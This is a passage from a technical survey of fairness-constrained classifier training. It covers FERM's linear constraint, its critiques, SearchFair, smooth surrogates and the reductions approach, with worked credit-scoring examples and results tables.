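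The released kernel code, *ferm.py*, instead adds one equation, Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ τ(xᵢ) = 0, to the optimisation problem of an ordinary SVM and leaves out the term ρu. The weight vector it returns is orthogonal to u, as required, but is generally not the best such vector. Adding the equation is equivalent to letting the model use the direction u without penalty during training, then deleting that part of the score at prediction time. Suppose u points along income, and savings are a good proxy for income. The modified kernel removes income before training, so the model puts more weight on savings. The released code fits both together, gives savings only the weight they get when income is also in the model, and then drops income. The two versions will usually give different classifiers, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method.

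With k groups, exact equality of average scores requires k − 1 conditions:

⟨w, u(1) − u(g)⟩ = 0 for g = 2, …, k

Each condition can remove one dimension from the set of permitted weight vectors. Four groups create three conditions, so a linear model with three features may have no permitted weights except zero, in which case it gives everyone the same score. The risk grows when a designer combines several sensitive attributes. Two sexes and five ethnic groups make ten groups and nine conditions, and each condition uses an average that may come from very few positive examples.

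### The preprocessing step for linear models

If the model is linear in the original features, the constraint at ε = 0 reduces to a change in the data. Orthogonality means that w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d = 0. Choose the feature i for which u has its largest entry in absolute value, and solve for its weight:

wᵢ = −Σ wⱼ uⱼ/uᵢ, summing over all j other than i

Substituting this into the score gives

f(x) = Σ wⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ uⱼ/uᵢ), again summing over all j other than i

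This is an ordinary linear model with one fewer feature, where x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − xᵢ uⱼ/uᵢ replaces each remaining feature xⱼ. Any linear model trained on the new features satisfies the constraint on the training data.

Suppose the bank has three features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: income x₁, savings x₂ and repayment history x₃. The creditworthy applicants have these averages:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
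|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Group b | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Difference u | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

The largest entry of u is 0.4, so i = 1. The ratio for savings is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the ratio for repayment history is 0. The bank replaces x₂ with x₂ − 0.25x₁, leaves x₃ as it is, and drops x₁. The average of the new savings feature is 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.25 in group a and 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 in group b. Each remaining feature now has the same average in both groups, and so does any weighted sum of them.

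The preprint by Donini and colleagues has the ratio upside down, as uᵢ/uⱼ. In the example, that would give x₂ − 4x₁, with averages of −2.0 and −0.5, and a division by zero for x₃. The version published at the NeurIPS conference has the correct ratio.

Income still affects the decision after the bank drops it as a feature. If the model gives the new savings feature a positive weight, income enters the score with a negative weight, so of two applicants with equal savings and repayment histories, the one with the lower income gets the higher score. The constraint equalises group averages but doesn't ensure that each feature has a sensible effect on individuals' scores.

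Any feature with a nonzero entry in u could serve as i without changing the set of permitted models. The trained model could still differ, because the penalty applies to the weights of the new features. If the bank had eliminated savings instead of income, the new feature would have been x₁ − 4x₂, which is −4 times the one above. A weight a quarter the size would then produce the same score, and its squared penalty would be one-sixteenth as large. Choosing the entry with the largest absolute value keeps every ratio between −1 and 1, which limits this effect.

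The result also depends on whether the features include the group itself. If the bank adds a fourth feature s, equal to 1 for group a and 0 for group b, its entry in u is 1, the largest, so the bank eliminates s. The new features are x₁ − 0.4s, x₂ − 0.1s and x₃, and the weights on income, savings and repayment history are all free again. In terms of the original features, the model subtracts 0.4w₁ + 0.1w₂ from the score of everyone in group a, which is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each group. This usually lets the model satisfy the constraint with less loss of accuracy, but the bank must then use each applicant's group when it decides. Oneto and Chiappa note that legal requirements often forbid this, while less strict rules allow the use of the attribute in training only. FERM without s fits the less strict rules, because it uses the group of each positive training example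 to compute u but doesn't use the group of a new applicant.

Because u is estimated from a sample, the new features are less reliable when a group is small. Suppose the training data contain 30 creditworthy members of group b, whose savings have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of their average savings is 0.2/√30 ≈ 0.037, more than a third of the 0.1 difference that the preprocessing is meant to remove. The preprocessing makes the averages match exactly on the training data despite this error, but they may not match on new applicants.

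### The synthetic experiment

Donini and colleagues first tested the linear method on artificial data, in which each combination of group and label forms a round cluster of points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

| Group and label | Mean | Variance | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, positive | (−1, −1) | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| a, negative | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| b, positive | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 200 |
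| b, negative | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1,000 |

The test set has the same composition. Group b has few positives, and they lie closest to the cluster of group b's negatives, so a standard classifier tends to label them negative. The researchers trained a standard linear SVM and the constrained one at many penalty strengths, and plotted each model's test error against its DEO. The constrained models were fairer and, by the researchers' description, kept a good level of accuracy. Histograms showed that under the constraint, positive test examples from the two groups had similar score distributions.

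The paper gives these results only as plots, but the means and variances are enough to estimate the size of the effect for a model that uses only the two coordinates and a threshold of zero. The weights (−1, −1) point from group a's negative cluster to its positive one, which is roughly the direction an unconstrained classifier would learn. The difference between the two groups' positive means is u = (−1.5, −0.5), and the weights (1, −3) are orthogonal to it.

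| Weights | TPR, a | TPR, b | DEO | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| (1, −3) | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

With the weights (1, −3), the average score of the positives is 2 in both groups. A small gap in the TPR remains because group a's scores are more spread out, so more of them fall below zero. The DEO falls by far more than the noise, since the standard error of group b's TPR is about 0.03 with 200 positive test examples. Accuracy also falls by a large amount, and choosing the best threshold for the constrained weights raises it only to about 0.77.

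The experiment's design suits the method because the groups differ mainly in the positions of their clusters, which is the kind of difference a constraint on averages corrects. The experiment confirms that the method works as intended when its assumptions roughly hold, but gives little information about how often they hold in real data.

### The reviews

In the public NeurIPS reviews of Donini and colleagues' paper, most of the four reviewers liked the approach's simplicity. They valued the formulation as empirical risk minimisation with one added constraint, the geometric interpretation of that constraint as orthogonality, and its reduction to preprocessing for linear models. One reviewer asked whether the ratio in the preprocessing step was inverted and whether the choice of i was arbitrary.

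The reviewers doubted the paper's novelty and scope. One noted that Quadrianto and Sharmanska had already matched error rates across groups in 2017, using a criterion that can compare entire distributions, whereas the linear loss compares only averages. Another called the theory mostly standard and regretted that the analysis of the convex version covered only one pair of losses. The harshest reviewer called the impact limited, objected to missing comparisons with related work, and disputed the paper's claim that earlier methods lacked proper analysis.

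The point about averages is the most serious, and the researchers largely conceded it. In the published paper, they acknowledge that the linear constraint matches only the first moment, but argue that the alternatives lead to non-convex problems. Oneto and Chiappa later wrote that methods that match all moments are preferable, apart from their non-convexity. The linear constraint is a reasonable compromise if the average captures most of the difference between the groups, which a user can check for any given dataset.

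One reviewer raised a more practical objection, that the experiments compared FERM only with methods that used the same linear representation. The reviewer would not have been surprised if a method that tackled the non-convex problem directly, with more flexible models such as decision forests, achieved both better accuracy and smaller gaps. The same reviewer expected FERM to be a useful baseline for later work, and *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) uses it as one, including both the linear and the kernel version among its in-training methods.

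### General fair empirical risk minimisation

The original FERM handles two labels and a sensitive attribute with a few categories. *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization* (Oneto, Donini and Pontil, 2019) extends it to numerical outcomes, such as exam marks, and numerical sensitive attributes, such as income. The extended method, G-FERM, divides the outcome into K bins and the sensitive attribute into Q bins. The user chooses the bins and treats values within one bin as indistinguishable. For example, when a university predicts students' marks, a difference of less than 5% of the mark range may be too small to count as unfair.

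Let P(k, q) be the probability that the prediction falls in outcome bin k, given that the true outcome is in bin k and the sensitive attribute is in bin q. A model is ε-general fair if

(1/KQ²) Σ |P(k, p) − P(k, q)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over all outcome bins k and all pairs p, q of attribute bins. With two labels, two groups and ε = 0, this is equalised odds. A nonzero ε needs care. In the same two-by-two case, the left side equals the TPR gap plus the FPR gap, divided by four, so an ε of 0.05 allows the two gaps to add up to 0.20. The optimisation problem omits the factor 1/KQ², and there an ε of 0.05 allows a total of only 0.025.

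The training method carries over. Each combination of bins has an average feature vector u(k, q), and the convex constraint limits the sum of |⟨w, u(k, p) − u(k, q)⟩| over all bins and pairs. At a tolerance of zero, each outcome bin adds Q − 1 orthogonality conditions. The guarantee has the same structure as Theorem 1, with a separate term for each combination of bins, so finer bins weaken it. Oneto and colleagues used data on 5,000 students at the University of Genoa, with ten outcome bins and, in one experiment, five income bins. An even split over the 50 combinations would leave 100 students in each. With B = √(1/n) as before, the slack would be about 0.4 for each pair of bins.

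Their other dataset, Communities and Crime, records crime rates in 1,994 US communities. The researchers split the communities into two groups by their share of black residents, with average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13. The results below are for the kernel method with ten outcome bins, a tolerance of zero and no sensitive attribute among the features. Error is the average percentage error, and unfairness is the sum of the differences in P(k, q).

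| Dataset | Model | Error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Unconstrained | 8.9 ± 0.7 | 0.17 ± 0.05 |
| Communities and Crime | G-FERM | 9.0 ± 0.7 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |
| Genoa students, by sex | Unconstrained | 13.7 ± 1.1 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Genoa students, by sex | G-FERM | 14.1 ± 1.2 | 0.06 ± 0.03 |

Unfairness fell by about a third on the crime data and by half on the student data, with little increase in error, but it did not reach zero on either dataset. With five bins for the sensitive attribute, the reductions were larger, but so were the increases in error. On the crime data, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.05 while the error rose from 8.9 to 10.5.

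The number of outcome bins had a much stronger effect. Going from 10 to 20 bins on the crime data reduced unfairness from 0.11 to 0.04 but raised the error from 9.0 to 14.8. The results were also very sensitive to the tolerance. When Oneto and colleagues raised it from zero to 0.01, the average error and unfairness were the same as for the unconstrained model in all eight combinations of dataset, model type and feature set. This seemingly strict tolerance had no visible effect because it applied to differences in average scores, not to the probabilities that define unfairness.

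## Checking that the relaxed constraint closes the real gap

The convex version of FERM equalises the average scores of the two groups' creditworthy applicants. But the bank approves anyone whose score is above zero, so a group's TPR depends only on the share of its creditworthy applicants with positive scores. One large positive score can offset several slightly negative ones in the average, but the applicants with negative scores are still rejected.

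Suppose each group has four creditworthy applicants.

| | Scores | Average score | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Group b | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 |

The averages are equal, so the model meets the relaxed constraint at a tolerance of zero. Its DEO is 0.50.

### Proposition 1

Donini and colleagues give a bound on this error. Let r(g) be the average of sign(f(x)) − f(x) over group g's positive training examples, where the sign is +1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one. Proposition 1 states that, on the training data,

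DEO ≤ ½ |m(f, a) − m(f, b)| + Δ̂, where Δ̂ = ½ (|r(a)| + |r(b)|)

The first term is the quantity that FERM constrains, and Δ̂ corrects for using scores in place of decisions. The bound holds because a group's TPR is (1 + its average sign)/2, and its average sign is m(f, g) + r(g). The DEO is therefore ½ |m(f, a) − m(f, b) + r(a) − r(b)|, which cannot exceed the sum of the separate terms.

In the example, the average sign is 0.5 in group a and −0.5 in group b, and both average scores are zero. This makes r(a) = 0.5 and r(b) = −0.5, so Δ̂ = 0.5. The bound is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the actual DEO.

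Donini and colleagues found much smaller corrections on real data: 0.06 on Adult, 0.05 on German Credit, 0.04 on COMPAS, and 0.03 on both Arrhythmia and Drug. On their synthetic data, the correction was 0.03, or 0.02 with the Lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero. They concluded that the linear constraint approximates the DEO well.

A small correction is good evidence only about the training data. On Drug, a correction of 0.03 and a tolerance of zero limit the training DEO to 0.03, but the average test DEO of the constrained models was between 0.05 and 0.10. A large correction doesn't prove that the constraint has failed. Dividing every score by 100 changes no decisions, but it brings the average scores close to zero. If both groups have a TPR of 0.90, the correction Δ̂ then rises to about 0.8, although the DEO is zero.

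### Where the linear constraint fails

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) raises three objections to linear constraints of this kind. It mostly discusses demographic parity, but its arguments also apply to equal opportunity if one looks only at the positive examples.

The first objection is that the constraint ignores the intercept, which cancels out of the difference in average scores. Changing the intercept adds the same constant to every score, which can greatly change the decisions, as it does in the example.

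| Constant added to every score | TPR, a | TPR, b | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All five models satisfy the relaxed constraint exactly, so training selects among them by loss alone. Only two have equal TPRs, and one of those refuses all the creditworthy applicants while the other approves them all.

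The second objection is that FERM cannot impose the condition in Proposition 1 during training, because requiring Δ̂ to be small is not a convex constraint. The designer can compute Δ̂ only once the model exists, and by then it is just as easy to compute the DEO itself. The proposition would be more useful if Δ̂ were small for every model in the set F, but Lohaus and colleagues doubt that such a set exists. An ordinary set of linear models does not qualify, because it includes versions of each model with scaled-down weights, and these have the large corrections described above.

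The third objection is that the constraint has little effect on flexible models. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 points from Adult with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which treats two examples as similar only if they lie close together. They varied the tolerance and the strength of the penalty on large weights, then measured the demographic parity gap on 1,000 test points. With a weak penalty, changing the tolerance did not affect the gap. Tightening the tolerance reduced the gap only when the penalty was strong enough to keep the model simple.

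A flexible model can change the scores of a few people without changing the others much. Suppose group b has 100 creditworthy applicants, and their average score is 0.2 below that of the other group's creditworthy applicants. Adding 4 points to the score of each of five applicants the bank already approves makes the averages equal without changing any decision. If those five scores were already above 1, their hinge loss stays at zero. Only the penalty on large weights discourages this solution.

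### Other convex surrogates

A surrogate is a function of the score that stands in for the exact count of approvals. Zafar and colleagues proposed one in 2017 that replaces the score with min(0, f(x)). Approved applicants all count as zero, so raising their scores further no longer helps satisfy the constraint. Refused applicants still count according to their distance from the threshold. In the example, the average of min(0, f(x)) is −0.3/4 = −0.075 in both groups, so this constraint is also satisfied despite the gap of 0.50. The surrogate does respond to the intercept, and Lohaus and colleagues found it closer to the true gap than the linear version on artificial data. But it creates a convex-concave problem, and the available algorithms may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

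*Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) keeps the problem convex by using different surrogates for the upper and lower limits on the demographic parity gap, which is the approval rate in group a minus the rate in group b. The convex function max{0, f(x) + 1} replaces the count in the upper limit, and the concave function min{f(x), 1} replaces it in the lower limit. These are the hinge versions, and other pairs are possible.

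They recognised that satisfying the surrogates doesn't guarantee a small real gap. In one of their examples, the surrogate gap is zero and the real gap is 0.25. In another, the real gap is zero and the surrogate gap is 0.5. They therefore derived upper and lower bounds on the real gap, which a designer can use to work out how strict the surrogate limits must be.

For the hinge versions, these bounds are too loose to use together. Let D be the largest gap that any classifier could produce on the data, and let d be the average score of group a minus that of group b. The bounds guarantee a gap of at most c in one direction only if d ≤ c − D, and in the other direction only if d ≥ D − c. No model can satisfy both conditions unless c is at least D, and then every classifier meets the limit anyway. Zhang and colleagues calculated D as 0.967 on Adult and 0.516 on a Dutch census dataset, so on Adult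 the bounds cannot guarantee any two-sided limit below 0.967.

Lohaus and colleagues found the same problem on a small artificial dataset with linear classifiers. With equal limits on the relaxed gap in both directions, the optimization had no solution for any limit up to 1.13, although a real gap can never exceed 1. When the relaxed gap could not fall below zero, there was no solution for upper limits up to 1.95.

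The surrogates can still work when a designer tunes the limits and gives up the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues did this on Adult and the Dutch data, and reached smaller gaps than two methods by Zafar and colleagues. D is also useful by itself, since data with D below the tolerance need no fairness constraint. If a college bases admission only on whether a student has high grades, and 51% of men and 48% of women do, no admission rule can produce a gap above 0.03.

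### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues propose a method, SearchFair, that uses a surrogate to steer the training but measures the real gap to decide when to stop. It trains a model by solving

minimise L̂(f) + λR(f) + βΩ(f)

Here R is a convex surrogate for the signed gap, such as the TPR of group a minus that of group b, and λ is its weight. Ω penalises large model weights with strength β. If the unconstrained model favours group a, increasing λ gradually moves the solution towards group b.

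Their continuity theorem states that the real gap changes continuously with λ, without jumps. The proof has two main steps.

1. The penalty makes the objective strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount k in every direction. A small change in λ then moves the solution only slightly. If R always lies between −B and B, the solutions for λ and λ′ are at most √(8B|λ − λ′|/k) apart.
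2. A slight change in the model reverses few decisions, as long as almost nobody has a score of exactly zero and each group's features follow a continuous distribution.

If the gap is positive at one value of λ and negative at another, it is therefore zero somewhere in between. SearchFair looks for that point by binary search. It first trains at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and checks that the two gaps have opposite signs. It then trains at the midpoint and keeps the half of the range in which the sign changes. After ten such steps the range is less than a thousandth of its original width, and SearchFair returns the model from the end whose gap is closer to zero. If the first two gaps have the same sign, the designer has to try a wider range or a different surrogate.

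The surrogate only has to push the gap past zero for this to work. It doesn't have to be accurate, so SearchFair can use the hinge functions of Zhang and colleagues without their bounds. The theorem applies to the gap in the whole population, but the search uses the gap in a sample. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an accurate model, and the model with a gap of zero may give everyone the same decision.

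Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with the linear constraint of Donini and colleagues on six datasets, with ten random splits of each. They excluded the sensitive attribute from the features, set the tolerance to zero, and chose the remaining settings for accuracy alone. The table shows average test results for equal opportunity with an RBF kernel. CelebA contains attributes of celebrity photographs, and the task is to predict whether the person is smiling.

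| Dataset | Unconstrained: DEO (error) | Linear constraint: DEO (error) | SearchFair: DEO (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.24 (0.18) | 0.17 (0.19) | 0.05 (0.20) |
| CelebA | 0.16 (0.15) | 0.15 (0.15) | 0.02 (0.16) |
| COMPAS | 0.23 (0.33) | 0.19 (0.33) | 0.09 (0.38) |
| Communities and Crime | 0.65 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.16) | 0.30 (0.19) |
| German Credit | 0.06 (0.26) | 0.03 (0.25) | 0.04 (0.26) |

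On the sixth dataset, the Dutch census, even the unconstrained model had a DEO of only 0.01. A non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues did about as well as SearchFair overall.

The clearest failure of the linear constraint came on CelebA with a linear kernel. The constrained model's average scores differed by only 0.03 between the groups on the test data, but its DEO was 0.22, barely below the unconstrained model's 0.26. SearchFair's model had a DEO of 0.01 and a difference in average scores of 0.38. Its error was 0.17, compared with 0.16 for the other two. The linear constraint therefore ruled out a model that was almost perfectly fair by DEO and nearly as accurate.

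SearchFair's results are weaker elsewhere. On Communities and Crime, its average DEO of 0.30 had a standard deviation of 0.13 across the splits, so its advantage over the linear constraint is uncertain. That dataset has only 1,500 training examples, and a gap that is zero on those may well reappear in the test set. On German Credit, which has 300 test examples, SearchFair showed no advantage. On Adult with a linear kernel, it reached a DEO of zero with an error of 0.24, the same error as a classifier that labels everyone negative.

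The comparison also doesn't test FERM exactly as Donini and colleagues used it. They select the kernel width and penalty by listing the settings with at least 90% of the best accuracy and taking the one with the lowest DEO. When Lohaus and colleagues repeated their experiments with this procedure, the linear constraint matched SearchFair on most datasets. With a linear kernel, it still failed on CelebA, and on Adult when the measure was equal opportunity. Lohaus and colleagues object that the selection procedure may then be producing the fairness instead of the constraint. This is a serious problem for someone who expects the tolerance to control the gap, though it matters little to someone who needs a single fair model.

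### Surrogates closer to the exact count

Later methods use surrogates that resemble the exact count more closely but make the problem non-convex. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(c × max(0, f(x))), which is zero for refused applicants and rises towards 1 for approved ones. A larger c matches the count more closely but makes training harder, because the function becomes almost flat except near the threshold.

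*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) combines smooth surrogates with hard limits on the gap. One surrogate is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−αt)), where t is how far the score is above the threshold and α is a scaling factor. The other is the smoothed step, a rounded version of a straight ramp from 0 to 1.

How closely the sigmoid matches the real gap depends heavily on the scaling factor α. For the eight scores in the opening example, the difference between the groups' average sigmoid values is 0.0002 at α = 1, 0.12 at α = 10, and 0.49 at α = 50, close to the real gap of 0.50. An unscaled sigmoid (α = 1) is nearly a straight line for such small scores, so it misses the gap just as the linear constraint does.

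Khatti and colleagues confirmed this with a small neural network on Adult and a linear model on a dataset of law students. They required the ratio of the two groups' approval rates to be at least a chosen value between 0 and 1. With the unscaled sigmoid, the trained models fell well short of the required ratio, while the unscaled smoothed step came close. With a scaling factor of 50, both surrogates gave almost exactly the required ratio. These results are for the training data, but the test results were similar.

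The smoothed step was more precise but slower to train. On Adult, an average training run took 380 minutes with it and 149 with a linear constraint. Strict limits could also produce trivial models. When Khatti and colleagues imposed a ratio of 0.8 together with a second fairness limit, accuracy on Adult fell to 75.7%, only 0.1 points above what labelling everyone negative would have given.

They also claim that if every surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the surrogate gap is at most ε, then the real gap is at most ε + γ. The correct bound is ε + 2γ, because the two groups' averages can each be off by γ in opposite directions. In the opening example, at α = 50, the surrogate gap is 0.490 and γ is 0.0067, so the published bound is 0.497, slightly below the real gap of 0.50. The corrected bound is 0.503. The condition on γ also requires scores to stay away from the threshold, which training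 doesn't ensure.

Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, return to convex problems with a stronger formulation for demographic parity. They give each person a variable z, which is 1 if the person's score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the gap is the difference between the groups' averages of z. Restricting z to 0 and 1 makes the formulation exact, but they found it impractical to solve for more than about 100 people. The simplest relaxation, which lets z take any value from 0 to 1, is useless because setting z to one half for everyone makes the gap zero whatever the scores are.

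Their formulation links z to the loss, so such fractional values can no longer hide a gap without increasing the loss. If z is one half, the formulation treats the person's score as the average of one score above the threshold and one below it, and uses the average of the two losses. Take a squared loss, a true outcome of 1, a threshold of 0 and a score of 0.5. With z = 1, the loss is 0.25. With z = ½, the split with the lowest average loss is into scores of 1 and 0, which have losses of 0 and 1, so the average loss is 0.5. Deza and colleagues solved problems with 2,000 people in about five seconds, although on small synthetic datasets they had difficulty bringing the gap below 0.07 with the relaxation alone.

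They also found that models trained with accurate constraints, including exact ones, tended to place many people's scores very close to the threshold of zero. A model can then meet the limit on the training data by moving some applicants just across the threshold, which hardly changes the loss. New applicants with slightly different features fall on the other side, and the gap reappears. The linear constraint and the surrogates of Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this because they give more weight to scores far from the threshold. Deza and colleagues instead require similar rates at several evenly spaced thresholds on both sides of zero, which tends to keep scores away from zero. With this change, their method did better on new data than the looser surrogates.

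Khatti and colleagues saw no such deterioration on Adult, but they trained on 26,048 people, while Deza and colleagues trained on 1,000, half of their sample. Crowding near the threshold is probably a greater risk with small samples, where moving a few people can close the gap.

### A checking routine

Whatever the surrogate, a designer can check its effect in a few steps.

1. Compute both groups' TPRs and the exact DEO on held-out data, meaning data that played no part in training or tuning, at the threshold the bank will use. Compute the DEO on the training data as well. If it is large there although the relaxed constraint holds, the relaxation has failed. If it is small there but large on the held-out data, the model has fitted the constraint to chance features of the sample.
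2. Add a small constant to every held-out score, then subtract it, and recompute the DEO each time. Large changes mean that many scores lie close to the threshold.
3. Retrain with several values of ε and keep all other settings fixed. For FERM, start from half the difference in average scores that the unconstrained model has on the training positives, because a larger tolerance has no effect, and go down to zero.
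4. See whether the held-out DEO falls as ε does, by more than its sampling error. If it doesn't, try a stronger penalty on large weights or a simpler kernel and repeat the test. If the gap still doesn't move, use a method that works with the exact rates.

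## Other ways to solve the constrained training problem

FERM constrains average scores because a count of approvals has no useful gradient. Several other methods keep the exact count, but they have to train many models or randomise decisions. Others replace the hard limit with a penalty on the fairness gap, which they add to the training loss.

### The reductions approach

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary classification problems with weighted examples. The designer chooses any learning algorithm that accepts weights, such as logistic regression or boosted decision trees, and the method runs it repeatedly with different weights.

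The method searches over randomised classifiers. A randomised classifier Q is a list of classifiers with a probability for each. For every applicant, the bank draws one classifier from the list and follows its decision. The error of Q and its TPR in each group are averages of its members' values, weighted by their probabilities. Both are linear in the probabilities, so the problem is convex even though it uses exact decisions.

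For equal opportunity with two groups, write gap(Q) for TPR(a) − TPR(b). The gap must not exceed ε in either direction, which gives two limits, each with a price λ₁ or λ₂ that cannot be negative. The Lagrangian adds the priced violations to the error:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + λ₁ (gap(Q) − ε) + λ₂ (−gap(Q) − ε)

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game. One player chooses Q to make L small, and the other chooses the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ to make it large, with λ₁ + λ₂ at most B. The second player does best by setting a limit's multiplier to B if Q breaks that limit, and by setting both multipliers to zero if Q meets both limits. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their choice, and when B is large, Q's error is close to the lowest that the limits permit.

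For fixed prices, the first player can always do best with a single classifier. Let λ be the net price λ₁ − λ₂, and let π(g) be the share of all training examples that are both creditworthy and in group g. Finding the best classifier means minimising the total of these costs:

| | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy, group a | λ/π(a) | 1 |
| Creditworthy, group b | −λ/π(b) | 1 |
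| Defaulter | 1 | 0 |

To use standard software, label each example with its cheaper decision and weight it by the difference between the two costs.

The second player adjusts the prices by the exponentiated-gradient rule. Each limit k has a running total θₖ, which starts at zero. After every round, the rule adds η times the violation, where η is a step size, and sets

λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂))

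The penalty for breaking a limit therefore grows quickly if the classifiers keep breaking it. The method returns a random mixture of all the classifiers found so far, each chosen with equal probability.

### A worked round

Suppose a bank has ten past borrowers and knows only their income band.

| Income | Creditworthy, group a | Creditworthy, group b | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 1 | 0 |
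| Middle | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The bank considers four classifiers. Approving only the high band makes one error and has a gap of 0.50, because it refuses one of group b's two creditworthy borrowers. Approving the high and middle bands makes two errors and has no gap. Approving everyone and approving nobody each make five errors and have no gap. We set ε = 0.25, B = 1 and η = 2.

1. Both totals start at zero, so each price is 1/3 and the net price is zero. The costs are then ordinary errors, and the learner returns the classifier that approves only the high band.
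2. Its gap of 0.50 exceeds the first limit by 0.25 and is 0.75 inside the second. The totals become 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and 2 × (−0.75) = −1.5, which gives prices of 0.574 and 0.078 and a net price of 0.496.
3. With π(a) = 0.3 and π(b) = 0.2, approving a creditworthy borrower now costs 0.496/0.3 = 1.65 in group a and −0.496/0.2 = −2.48 in group b. Since refusal costs 1, the software receives group a's creditworthy borrowers with the label "refuse" and a weight of 0.65, and group b's with the label "approve" and a weight of 3.48.
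4. The total cost is 3.48 for approving the high band, 2.00 for the high and middle bands, and 5.00 for everyone or nobody. The learner returns the classifier that approves the high and middle bands.

The average of these two classifiers has an error of 0.15 and a gap of 0.25. No mixture within the tolerance has a lower error, and the best single classifier within it has an error of 0.20. The algorithm would still continue after these two rounds, because it stops only when neither player could gain more than a chosen amount ν, and the second player could gain 0.10 by setting both Lagrange multipliers to zero.

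Under this mixture, a coin toss decides whether a middle-income applicant gets a loan. Two identical applicants can receive different decisions, which a lender may be unable to defend to customers or a regulator.

### Guarantees and results

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the algorithm stops after at most

4ρ²B² log(K + 1) / ν²

rounds. K is the number of limits, and ρ is the largest amount by which any classifier can miss a limit in either direction (0.75 in the example). On the training data, the returned mixture has an error within 2ν of the best permitted one and exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B.

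These worst-case figures can be very pessimistic. To guarantee an excess of at most 0.01 in the example with ν = 0.01, B must be 102. The bound is then about 257 million rounds, although the best mixture appeared after two.

The guarantee also assumes that the learner always finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Weighted logistic regression minimises a smooth loss instead, so the theorem is only a guide in practice. Predictions for new applicants have a further error that depends on the number of positive examples in each group, as in the FERM theorem. The reductions approach removes the error from the relaxation, but small groups are just as much of a problem.

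A designer who needs a single classifier can use the grid-search version, which trains one classifier for each setting of the net Lagrange multipliers and keeps the one with the preferred trade-off. With two groups, the search covers one multiplier for equal opportunity and two for equalised odds. With four groups, equalised odds requires six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too many to search. In the ten-borrower example, grid search can find either of the two useful classifiers but not the mixture, so its error at ε = 0.25 is 0.20.

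Agarwal and colleagues tested demographic parity and equalised odds with logistic regression and boosted trees on Adult, COMPAS, a law school dataset and the Dutch census. The exponentiated-gradient method matched or dominated two pre-processing methods and one post-processing method, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting, one of the pre-processing methods, often left a substantial gap. Grid search sometimes missed the smallest gaps on the training data but performed almost identically to exponentiated gradient on the test data, which weakens the case for randomising. The comparison did not include FERM.

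### Exact rates with a proxy for the gradients

The reductions approach retrains a model in every round, which takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. Such networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights slightly after each minibatch, a small random sample of the training data. SGD needs a gradient, but the exact rates have a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

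Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) observe in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* that only one of the two players needs the gradient. The player who adjusts the model has to know how the gap would change with the weights, but the player who sets the Lagrange multipliers needs only the size of the gap, which can be found by counting decisions. Their method, the proxy-Lagrangian, gives the first player a smooth upper bound on each constraint, such as a hinge function, and the second player the exact rates. SearchFair divides the work in a similar way.

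The two players no longer optimise the same function, which makes an ordinary equilibrium hard to compute. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker kind of equilibrium is enough. For a convex loss and convex proxies, their algorithm finds a randomised classifier that nearly satisfies the exact constraints. The accuracy guarantee is weaker because it compares the result only with models that satisfy the stricter proxy constraints.

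Training produces a long sequence of candidate models. A final step measures the error and exact rates of each model, then solves a linear program to find the best mixture. With m constraints, the mixture needs at most m + 1 models, so the bank can store a handful of models instead of hundreds.

They tested the method on Adult with linear models and four constraints. The TPR of women, men, black people and white people each had to be at least 95% of the overall TPR. The table gives test results for the two groups that started below that level.

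| Training | Models in the mixture | Error | TPR of women, relative to overall | TPR of black people, relative to overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge function for both players | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
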